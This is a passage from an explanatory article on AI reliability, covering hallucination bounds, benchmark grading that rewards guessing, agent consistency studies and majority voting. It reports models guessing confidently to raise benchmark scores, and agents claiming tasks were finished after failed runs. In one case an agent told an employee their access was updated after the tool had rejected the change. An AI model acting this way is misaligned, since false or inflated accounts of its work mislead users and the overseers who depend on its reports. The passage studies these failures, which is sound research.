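To calculate a number from the bound, we need to know how often the exam rule must fail. We can work this out for birthdays because no pattern connects a name with a date, so a model cannot infer a birthday that is missing from its training data. Kalai and colleagues define the singleton rate as the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the total number of training examples.

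Suppose the training data contain 100 million statements of someone's birthday. Many repeat the birthdays of famous people such as Einstein, but 20 million people appear only once, perhaps in an obituary. The singleton rate is then 20%. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses this rate to estimate how much is missing from a sample. By this estimate, about a fifth of further birthday questions, drawn in the same way, will be about people who do not appear in the data at all. The base model can only guess their birthdays. It could in principle memorise the birthdays that appear once, so the singleton rate matters mainly as an estimate of how often questions will be about people missing from the data.

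For *N* training examples, the theorem states that with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

In the example, the bound is 20% minus 0.5%, minus 1.5%, minus *δ*, or about 18% for a well-calibrated model. The third term grows as the collection shrinks. With a million statements it is about 12%, which lowers the bound to less than 8%, and with a few thousand the bound falls below zero and is useless. Kalai and colleagues also proved that some calibrated method achieves an error rate of at most about 20.1% in the example, so the lower bound could not be much higher.

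The theorem applies to text sampled from the model's probabilities at temperature 1. Greedy decoding changes those probabilities and so breaks the theorem's calibration assumption, but this doesn't help with a birthday missing from the training data. Whichever date greedy decoding picks has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, and the server will repeat it to everyone who asks. Greedy decoding would help only if "I don't know" were the most probable reply.

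### What the bound leaves open

The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each fact has only one wording, and that users' questions follow the same distribution as the training examples. Real conditions are usually worse on all three counts, so Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates in practice. They also assume that facts are random and independent, which is reasonable for birthdays. But a model can often infer a person's likely nationality from a name, or a town's climate from its location, so the singleton rate would overstate the errors on such questions.

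Some errors have other causes. DeepSeek-V3 probably failed to count the Ds in DEEPSEEK because it processes the word as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K instead of separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spells the word out and reliably gets the correct answer, 1. A better model can therefore remove this kind of error, but reasoning can't supply the birthday of someone who never appeared in the training data.

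The bound also does not make hallucination inevitable in finished products. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers from a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated because its output looks nothing like the training text, so it does not contradict the theorem. The singleton rate also does not predict the errors of a system that looks the birthday up, since the date is then in the model's input. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) proved in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* that a program can learn to generate some collections of formal languages only if it is allowed to make errors at a certain rate. These languages are infinite mathematical objects, and the result does not give an error rate for a chatbot.

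### Why grading rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when a fact is missing, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", the same as for a wrong answer. Under such grading, guessing can raise a model's score but not lower it, since even a randomly chosen day of the year has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point.

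Suppose two models take a 100-question test, and both can answer 60 of the questions. The first abstains on the remaining 40. The second guesses on them, gets 10 right and 30 wrong, and scores 70 points to the first model's 60.

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

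*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. The table gives the expected score of answering at four thresholds. (The paper gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but its formula yields 3.)

| Probability of being right | No penalty (*t* = 0) | Penalty 1 (*t* = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (*t* = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (*t* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
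| 1/365 | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |

With a penalty of 1, the cautious model in the example still scores 60, and the guessing model drops to 40. Some school examinations, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used such penalties.

The argument shows why a developer who wants to lead the rankings would prefer a model that guesses. But Kalai and colleagues' evidence for it is a survey of grading rules. They did not train models under different rules and compare their hallucination rates. A penalty for wrong answers also helps only if the model's confidence is roughly accurate. A model that is 95% confident of answers that are right half the time would still guess at a threshold of 0.9.

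### How much current models guess

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, introduced a benchmark that penalizes wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. A correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one and an abstention scores zero, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.5. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), all but three of the models it tested at the time were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. Version 1.1, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy.

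The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, not among all the answers it gives. A model that answers 99 questions correctly and one wrongly therefore has a rate of 100%, while a model that answers one correctly and declines the other 99 has a rate of 0%.

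The next table separates the two. The accuracy and net score for Claude Fable 5.2 come from the benchmark's page, and the published figures for the other models come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The shares of wrong answers, the accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5 and the hallucination rate of Claude Fable 5.2 are calculated from those figures. Rounding may shift these calculated values by about a point, and Fable's hallucination rate by several points.

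| Model and reasoning effort | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | 12% | 57% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65% | 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 2% | 4% | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score of any model. It guesses on more than half of the questions it cannot answer correctly, but it has fewer such questions than the others. Gemini 4 Argon answers fewer than half the questions correctly but gives a wrong answer to only about one in fifty.

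Which model is better depends on how serious a mistake is. If the penalty for a wrong answer were nine points instead of one, the same responses would give Argon about 29 points and Carbon about 17, while Fable would fall to −29 and Opus to about −91. This comparison is a little unfair to the Claude models, which might abstain more often if their instructions mentioned the penalty.

OpenAI's newest models also guess often. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. The newer Astra guesses more than GPT-6 Astra, which had a rate of 50% in October. Large reductions are possible, though. On the older set of questions, the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra without a loss of accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership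 with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%, so a low rate does not require a powerful model.

Other organisations use the term "hallucination rate" for different measurements. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that OpenAI published a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and later changed it to 2%. Readers cannot compare these figures with the 50% that Artificial Analysis measured for the same model.

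Leaderboards have begun to change as Kalai and colleagues recommended. In Artificial Analysis' overall ranking, accuracy on this benchmark counts for 10% and avoiding hallucination for 5% (*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). In the example with 100 questions, the cautious model would get 11 points, 6 for accuracy and 5 for never guessing wrongly, while the guessing model would get 7, all for accuracy. The incentive seems to have some effect on the rankings, since Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's gains partly to fewer hallucinations.

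### Inside the choice to answer or abstain

A model may abstain too rarely even when its internal calculations contain signs that it should. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues studied this in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026), using greedy decoding on ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They took 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. The unanswerable examples included questions with no definite answer, questions about a passage that does not contain the answer, and questions that require several documents, one of which was missing.

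Their measure, the commit-abstain margin, uses only the logits for the first token of the reply. They collected the tokens that the models use to begin phrases such as "Don't know" or "Insufficient evidence", and subtracted the highest logit among these from the highest logit among all other tokens. If the margin is positive, the model leans towards answering. The sign agreed with what the model then wrote in 97.6% of cases. For one unanswerable question, the margin in the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 was 3.25. By the softmax formula, this made the leading answer token about 26 times as probable as the leading abstention token at temperature 1.

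When an answerable and an unanswerable question were paired at random, the answerable one had the higher margin about 81% of the time, averaged over all models and datasets. But the margin was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in the best model to 41% in the worst. For those questions, greedy decoding would produce an unsupported answer on nearly every run.

To find out where the margin comes from, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each attention head and to each block that processes tokens between the attention steps. They trained the gates to raise the margin for answerable questions and lower it for unanswerable ones, then applied pressure to open all the gates in one run and close them all in another. In the median model, about 5% of the components resisted this pressure, and these make up the circuit in the paper's title. Components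 that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the lead for answering.

A tenfold amplification of the components that favour answering almost eliminated unnecessary abstentions. Amplifying the components that favour abstaining barely reduced unsupported answers, even at a thousandfold, so their effect does not simply scale with their strength. A small classifier that takes the whole circuit as input decided correctly 12.2 percentage points more often than the margin alone and cut unnecessary abstentions by a factor of 2.5. The method also worked on models with 27 to 35 billion parameters.

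The results suggest that models can avoid some hallucinations without any new knowledge. But the results may not apply to the leading commercial models, which are probably much larger. A question with no answer also differs from a question about an obscure birthday, which has an answer that the model lacks. The classifier lowers the error rate, but it also makes mistakes and doesn't guarantee a maximum error rate.

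### What a clean series of tests proves

Developers could instead test a model until they are satisfied that it rarely fails, but even passing every test gives them only an upper bound on its failure rate. If a model fails with probability *p* on each use, it passes *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the largest *p* for which this probability is at least 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

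| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |

Ten thousand tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of about 300 in a million uses. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the tests cannot establish that. To lower the upper bound on the failure rate to one in a million, a developer would need three million tests without a failure, and someone or something would have to judge every answer correctly. A single failure among *n* tests raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

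The tests must also be independent. If a server is fully repeatable, running one prompt 10,000 times with greedy decoding gives 10,000 copies of the same result, which count as a single test. With sampling, the repetitions provide information, but only about that prompt. The hundred answers of "Canberra", for instance, put the failure rate for that exact question below about 3%.

For the bound to apply to real use, the test questions must be a random sample of what users will ask. Suppose a developer tests a chatbot on 10,000 birthdays of famous people, which models seldom get wrong, and finds no errors. If a fifth of users' questions ask for the birthdays of people missing from the training data, and the chatbot always guesses, it will give almost 200,000 wrong answers per million questions. The bound still holds, but only for questions like those in the test. Attackers make the problem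 worse because they search for inputs that cause errors.

Even a random sample can miss a systematic error. If a model always gets one type of question wrong, and that type makes up one in 10,000 uses, 10,000 random tests have a 37% chance of not including it.

### What a proof about the network could cover

For small neural networks, formal verification can replace a sample of test inputs with a proof that covers every input in a stated set. In 2017, Katz and colleagues used their verifier, Reluplex, to prove properties of networks for an experimental aircraft collision-avoidance system, for example that one of them always advises no manoeuvre when the other aircraft is far enough away. Other verifiers can prove that an image classifier gives the same label when no pixel changes by more than a small amount, or that a small text classifier does so when someone replaces words with listed synonyms.

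Such proofs become harder very quickly as the network grows. Each of the aircraft networks had 300 units that could be on or off, which allows 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. A verifier avoids checking most of them by calculating limits on what each layer can produce, but these limits usually get looser from layer to layer. Large language models have billions of parameters, use more complicated operations, and run again for every token they write. A prompt of 20 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary can take about 10⁹⁴ forms. Current verifiers cannot cover open-ended chatbot use at that scale.

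Many proofs also treat the network's numbers as exact, but a real server rounds them, in an order that may depend on the batch. When two tokens are nearly tied, a property that holds for the exact network can fail on the server. Batch-invariant routines at least keep the order the same regardless of the batch, so a proof has only one calculation to describe.

A faster verifier would still need a precise statement to prove, such as "the label does not change". "The answer is true" is not precise enough, because truth depends on the world outside the network. The proof could instead compare answers with a list of questions and their correct answers, but a short list would need no sophisticated proof. On a repeatable server, checking each answer once is enough as long as nothing in the system changes, though storing the checked answers would achieve the same. For questions outside the list,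 the proof would have nothing to compare the answers with. Proofs about a single output are more practical, since a proof checker can examine a finished mathematical argument without analysing the network that wrote it.

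## How much agents vary from run to run, and how errors build up

An agent has to get a series of steps right, and people who rely on it will usually give it similar tasks repeatedly. In 2026, several research groups measured how often agents succeed when they repeat a task. Agents often failed at tasks they had completed before, and some agents with nearly the same average success rate differed widely in how many tasks they completed on every attempt.

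### Counting successes over repeated attempts

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all *k* succeed. If every attempt has the same probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

pass^k = *p*ᵏ

For a task with *p* = 0.6, pass@8 is 99.9% and pass^8 is 1.7%. Pass@k is the useful figure for a programmer who can test several drafts and keep one that works. Pass^k matters more to a company whose agent issues refunds with nobody checking them.

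Researchers don't know *p*, so they run the task *n* times and count the successes, *c*. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, set out the standard estimates, which Chen and colleagues introduced for pass@k in 2021 and Yao and colleagues for pass^k in 2024:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k ≈ C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

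Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. If three of five runs succeeded, there are ten possible pairs of runs. Both runs succeeded in three pairs and both failed in one, so the estimated pass^2 is 0.3 and the estimated pass@2 is 0.9. Some researchers use a simpler estimate of pass^k, (*c*/*n*)ᵏ, which gives 0.36 here. It is too high on average because it treats the runs as drawn with replacement, so the same successful run can count more than once.

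### What an average hides

Two agents can each succeed in 60% of their runs on a benchmark but differ in how much their results vary from run to run. If agent A has a 60% chance of success in each attempt at every task, its chance of succeeding in all eight attempts (pass^8) is under 2%, and its chance of succeeding at least once in eight (pass@8) is almost 100%. If agent B always succeeds on 60% of the tasks and never succeeds on the rest, its pass^8 and pass@8 are both 60%.

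Retrying usually helps with A, because its failures happen by chance, but is useless with B, because its failures are systematic. However, B's operator can find out which tasks it fails and give those to someone else, whereas A's operator can't trust it with any task.

To tell such agents apart, researchers have to calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results. Raising the overall average success rate to the power *k* would give 1.7% for both.

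Running each task many times also doesn't make up for having too few tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulated a benchmark with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each. As an estimate for tasks of that kind in general, the average success rate had a standard error of 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks would have given a standard error of 2.5 points, which is far too small.

A few successes also don't prove that an agent always succeeds at a task. By the same calculation as for a series of tests with no failures, five successes out of five are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%, and 20 out of 20 with a rate of up to 14%.

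### Similar averages, different agents

The largest of these studies, *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), introduced a benchmark called Thinkingbox. It ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as refunds, hotel bookings, insurance claims and IT requests. The agent talks to a customer, played by another model, and changes records in a database through tool calls. A program then compares the database with the expected result. A run passes only if the agent made every required change and no others, and a few tasks also have requirements for the agent's final message.

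| Model | Average success | pass@20 | Published pass^20 | Tasks passed in all 20 runs | Tasks failed in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 30.6% | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 86.8% | 22.0% | 82 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 88.6% | 25.4% | 102 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 46.9% | 231 | 147 |
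| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 17.6% | 68 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 10.9% | 38 | 54 |

Kimi-K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, has the highest pass@20 of all 18 models, at 93.89%, but a pass^20 of only 17.60%. The true gap is probably wider, because the published pass^20 figures generally use the simpler estimate. Kimi-K3 passed all 20 runs on 68 of the 507 tasks (13.4%). Claude Opus 5's published pass^20 matches its count of 241 tasks, so the counts allow a fairer comparison than the percentages.

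GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 come close to the imaginary agents. Their averages differ by less than one percentage point, but Astra had mixed results on 129 tasks and Kimi-K3 on 408. On those tasks, both models succeeded in roughly half of their runs. Astra passed another 231 tasks in every run and failed 147 in every run.

Some of this variation comes from the simulated customer, whose wording changes between runs. A real customer's wording would vary too, so the figures are relevant to practice, but they don't isolate the agent's randomness.

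A high pass@20 is also less useful than it looks, because Li and colleagues restored the database before every attempt, while a real agent's second attempt would start from whatever its first attempt had done. Someone also has to recognise which attempt succeeded. In 85% of the 79,853 failed runs that Li and colleagues examined from 12 of the models, the agent ended the conversation normally, with a message that marked the task as done. In 67%, it had also made a tool call of the kind that changes records, and its last tool response showed no error, so an operator who looked only at these signs would have accepted those runs as successes.

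### How often a recorded success holds up

Most benchmarks publish the result of a single run. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) tested whether such results are repeatable. They ran five models five times each on the same 50 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks that sorts scores into pass, partial and fail. The share of tasks that changed category between runs ranged from 18% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

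They also used public results from Terminal-Bench, a set of 66 tasks that an agent carries out by typing computer commands. Five models, most of them newer, had 180 passes between them on the first of five runs. In 68 of those cases, the model failed the same task in at least one later run. Claude Fable 5.1 did so on 21 of the 43 tasks it had first passed, and Claude Opus 5.5 on 13 of 47.

In a larger set of 87 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 24 at least once in five runs but only 12 in all five. Most of the variation came from a minority of tasks, and the score on the median task barely changed between runs.

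Five runs give only a rough measure of stability. The 50 tasks in the main comparison were randomly selected from the full set of 87. With the same settings, Sonnet's results changed category on 46% of the 50 in one series of runs and on 25% of the 87 in another. Sediqin and colleagues calculate that a random selection should have contained about 13 unstable tasks, but they found 23.

Newer models did not always vary less from run to run. On Agents' Last Exam, 38% of tasks changed category for Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 22% for the older Claude Opus 5. On Terminal-Bench, however, the newer model varied less.

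Besides stability, the study checked whether the benchmark's grading program gave the same verdict again, whether the agent had worked out its answer or simply written it down, and whether the agent's claim to have finished was true. On Agents' Last Exam, 19 of 84 recorded passes met all four conditions, as did 76 of 180 on Terminal-Bench.

### What makes agents inconsistent

At Princeton University, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, treated reliability as more than repeated success. Drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous, they divided it into four dimensions:

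- Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is whether it still succeeds when a tool fails, a data format changes or someone rephrases the request.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence indicates when it will succeed.
- Safety is how rarely it breaks rules and how little harm follows when it does.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and ran each task five times. One benchmark was GAIA, with 165 tasks that involve web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. The other was τ-bench, in which the agent handles requests to an airline. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. They set the temperature to zero except for reasoning models, which don't offer that setting.

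Over the two years, accuracy rose much faster than reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Every model's outcomes were inconsistent from run to run, even at temperature zero, where the remaining variation comes from sources such as rounding on busy servers. Agents tended to choose the same types of action on each run but in a different order. Their computing use also varied widely, especially on GAIA.

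Rabanser and colleagues tested robustness by making tools fail at random with a probability of 20%, and most models coped well. The models coped less well when GPT-4o reworded the instructions in five ways without changing the meaning, which is surprising because a broken tool seems like a more serious problem. One possible reason is that a failed tool returns an error message that the agent can react to, while nothing alerts the agent when it misreads an instruction. Rewording reduced some models' accuracy much more than others', and the newest models generally did somewhat better.

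Larger models were generally better at judging their own confidence, more robust and safer, but smaller models were often equally or more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. Their measure of consistency may also contribute. For each task it takes the share of successful runs, *p̂*, and calculates

(2*p̂* − 1)²

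The consistency score is 1 for five successes in five runs, 0.36 for four and 0.04 for three. Five failures also score 1, so a model that fails nearly every task looks very consistent. Pass^k doesn't have this problem, because a task that always fails adds nothing to it.

Experiments with agents that operate a desktop computer give more direct evidence about causes. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested agents on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in ordinary software. An agent built on GPT-5 completed about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs but only about 36% in all ten. The researchers then changed one condition at a time and measured how many tasks each agent completed in all of three runs.

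| Change | Agent | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature zero with batch-invariant routines | OpenCUA | 12.5% | 18.0% |
| | UI-TARS-1.5 | 15.2% | 20.5% |
| | Qwen3-VL-8B | 22.2% | 16.6% |
| Cosmetic changes to the screen | GPT-5 | 45.4% | 41.6% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 55.7% |
| | Kimi 2.5 | 35.7% | 35.5% |
| Clearer instructions | GPT-5 | 45.4% | 57.6% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% |
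| | Kimi 2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% |

Removing the randomness from the model helped two agents and hurt the third. All three agents' results still varied from run to run, since the number of tasks each agent completed in every one of three runs was lower than its average per run. One likely reason is that the input from a desktop is rarely exactly the same twice.

Clearer instructions helped all three agents in that test, probably because a vague request can reasonably be read in several ways and the agent may choose a different one each time. The result somewhat overstates the gain for real users, because the researchers wrote the clarifications with the help of the grading program, which a real user can't consult. Users can still often say more precisely what they want.

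### Failures that recur on every attempt

Some failures hardly vary from run to run. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 97 industrial quality-control tasks, with three attempts at each. Depending on the model, agents completed 23% to 37% of the tasks at least once and 10% to 29% all three times.

The tasks require an agent to stop or change course if an early check fails. In one task, inspectors sort circuit boards into good and bad, and the agent must check whether the inspectors agree with an answer key before it analyses the factory's reject rate. In one version of the data, the inspectors don't agree with the key well enough, so the reject rate means little. All 13 agents calculated the agreement correctly but then analysed the reject rate anyway.

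Peng and colleagues found this pattern across the benchmark when they compared decisions at the same point in the same task, with data that either did or did not justify continuing. Agents chose correctly 92% of the time when they should have continued, but only 19% of the time when they should not have. In 272 of the decisions where the agent should not have continued, it had correctly reported the disqualifying value, yet it still took the wrong route in 201 of them.

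The scoring is strict because it counts a forbidden calculation as an error even if the agent's report warns readers not to rely on it. But experts who read a sample of the reports still estimated that agents acted on invalid evidence in 47% of the cases where they should have stopped or changed course.

The error was systematic in a follow-up experiment with 32 of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra made the right decision in 21% of the cases where it should have stopped, and its decisions differed between three attempts on only 4% of the tasks, so running it again would almost always have produced the same mistake. Adding a paragraph that said a justified early stop counts as finished work raised its accuracy in these cases to 70%. However, the model also more often stopped when it should have continued, which lowered its accuracy in those cases from 81% to 70%. The same paragraph had no effect on DeepSeek-V4-Pro,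 which still made the right decision in only 19% of the cases where it should have stopped. A plain statement of the statistical rules raised this to 44%.

### How errors build up over many steps

If a task has *n* independent steps that each succeed with probability *q*, and a single mistake ruins the result, the whole task succeeds with probability *q*ⁿ. This is the formula for pass^k with steps in place of attempts.

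| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would complete only about 37% of tasks with 100 steps. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise that to about 90%, so small improvements per step matter a lot. This calculation is often wrong as a forecast because its assumptions rarely hold, though people often cite it to argue that long tasks are out of reach for agents.

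The assumption that mistakes are final doesn't always hold, because an agent can see an error message and correct its command, as a programmer would. If an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten of them, only 0.1% of its steps leave an uncorrected mistake, and it completes about 90% of 100-step tasks.

The Thinkingbox results suggest that agents do repair many errors. Claude Opus 5 averaged 10.4 tool calls and 1.7 error responses per run. If each call had failed independently at that rate and every error had made the run fail, it would have passed about 16% of its runs, but it passed 66.5%. The errors could all have occurred in the failed runs only if those runs averaged five each. Some errors were probably harmless, though, such as a search with no result.

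When agents failed, they had often not recovered from an error. Li and colleagues put 96% of Claude Opus 5's failures in a category that covers tool errors, unmet conditions and unsuccessful searches from which the agent did not recover. In one run by another agent, an employee with read-only access to a program asked for permission to make changes. The tool rejected the change with a message that the employee already had access. The agent ignored this message and told the employee that it had updated the access.

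On long tasks, an agent's ability to notice and repair mistakes can matter as much as how rarely it makes them. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues told agents that an attempt had failed and let them try again up to five times, Kimi 2.5 completed 49.6% of the tasks in all three runs, up from 35.7%. When they also explained what was wrong, the figure rose to 63.4%. But the feedback came from a program that could check the result, which an agent working alone may not have.

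The formula also assumes that errors are independent. Suppose every task has 100 steps, and an agent makes no mistakes on half of its tasks but makes them in 2% of the steps on the other half. Its average error rate is still 1% per step, but it completes all of the easy tasks and 13% of the hard ones. Its overall success rate is 57%, far above the 37% that the formula predicts. Whenever errors are concentrated in some tasks, the formula underestimates the overall success rate.

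Correlation can also make matters worse by preventing repairs. An agent that misunderstands a rule will probably misapply it again when it reviews its work. The agents in DMAIC-Bench could see the failed check and still went on. Early mistakes can also cause later ones, so a per-step success rate measured on short, separate tasks may overestimate how often an agent succeeds at step 80 of a long task.

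### Is unreliability only a lack of capability?

A sceptic could object that these measurements add nothing new, because a model that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. On this view, developers need only make their models more capable, and reliability will follow. Some of the evidence supports this. In the Princeton study, reasoning models were generally more reliable than others. On Thinkingbox, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on 70 tasks and Claude Opus 5 on 241, and the average rose too.

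Rabanser and colleagues reply that the argument holds only at perfect accuracy, which current agents are far from reaching on realistic tasks. They expect this to continue, because researchers design harder benchmarks as models improve. Users will probably also give better agents harder work.

Whether the objection is right also depends on what "capability" means. If it means the average success rate, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 are about equally capable on Thinkingbox, yet Astra succeeded in all 20 runs on more than three times as many tasks. GPT-5.4 had a higher average than Astra but succeeded in all 20 runs on only 128 tasks, compared with Astra's 231. If capability means being able to complete a task at least once, Kimi-K3 was the most capable of all 18 models, but six others succeeded in all 20 runs on more tasks than it did. The objection is certain to hold only if capability means succeeding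 in every run, which makes it true by definition.

That count of six needs care with close cases, but training gives further evidence that a model's reliability can improve without much change in which tasks it can do. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B by reinforcement learning in the Thinkingbox environment, and its average success rose from 51.7% to 60.8%. Milletarì and Kundu found that its pass@20 hardly changed. The training seems to have made the model succeed more often on tasks it could already do occasionally, with little effect on which tasks it could do at all. Clearer instructions also made the desktop agents more reliable without any change to the models.

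An agent's average success rate guarantees reliability only when it is very high. For a given average *p*, pass^k can range from *p*ᵏ, if all tasks are equally hard, to *p*, if each task always succeeds or always fails. An agent that averages 99% must have a pass^20 of at least 82%, but at an average of 95% it could be as low as 36%.

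## Drawing several answers and comparing them

If a model's answers vary from run to run, an operator can ask the same question several times and keep the most common answer. This needs no search engine, calculator or other outside tool. It works well against random errors, but if the model tends to give the same wrong answer, repeating the question makes the method more likely to return it.

### Majority voting

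Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced the method for language models in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). The model samples many solutions to the same problem, writing out its reasoning each time. Software then compares only the final answers and picks the most common one. This helps because a hard problem often has several routes to the right answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong ones. PaLM-540B, a Google model from 2022, solved 56.5% of the GSM8K word problems with a single answer to each and 74.4% with a vote among 40 answers, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

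The arithmetic is simplest for a question with two possible answers. Suppose each draw has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. A vote among five is right if at least three of them are, which has a probability of

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

The three terms are the chances of exactly three, four and five right answers. If each draw has only a 40% chance of being right, the same calculation gives 0.32, so the vote does worse than a single answer. Adding more votes makes the majority more accurate when each draw is right more than half the time, and less accurate when each is right less than half the time.

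| Chance that one answer is right | 5 votes | 25 votes | 101 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 68% | 85% | 98% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% | 2% |

Voting makes the result more repeatable in every row, including the last, where 101 votes produce the same wrong answer 98% of the time.

With more than two possible answers, the right one only has to be more common than each of the others to win the vote. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and spreads the rest evenly over seven wrong answers, a vote over many samples will almost always be right. If one wrong answer has a probability of 40%, the vote will almost always be wrong. *Escape Sky-high Cost* (2024) derives the general rule that, as the number of samples grows, the vote settles on the model's most probable final answer. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective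 on Answer Aggregation* (2025) describes the vote as converging "towards the true answer", but that happens only if the true answer is the most probable one.

Greedy decoding has a similar limit, but voting is often more accurate because it adds up all the lines of reasoning that end in the same answer.

### Why draws from one model fail together

The table applies to one question at a time. A model that scores 60% on a benchmark will not necessarily score 68% with five votes, because it may get the same questions wrong every time, as agents do with some tasks. Each draw uses fresh random numbers but comes from the same model and prompt, so a misconception affects them all.

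Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured the effect of voting on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level, four-option science questions. A vote among 64 answers raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 34.2% to 36.9%, and that of Llama-3-8B from 27.3% to 31.3%. But it lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. That chance fell by 47 percentage points on the worst-affected question and rose by more than 60 on a few others.

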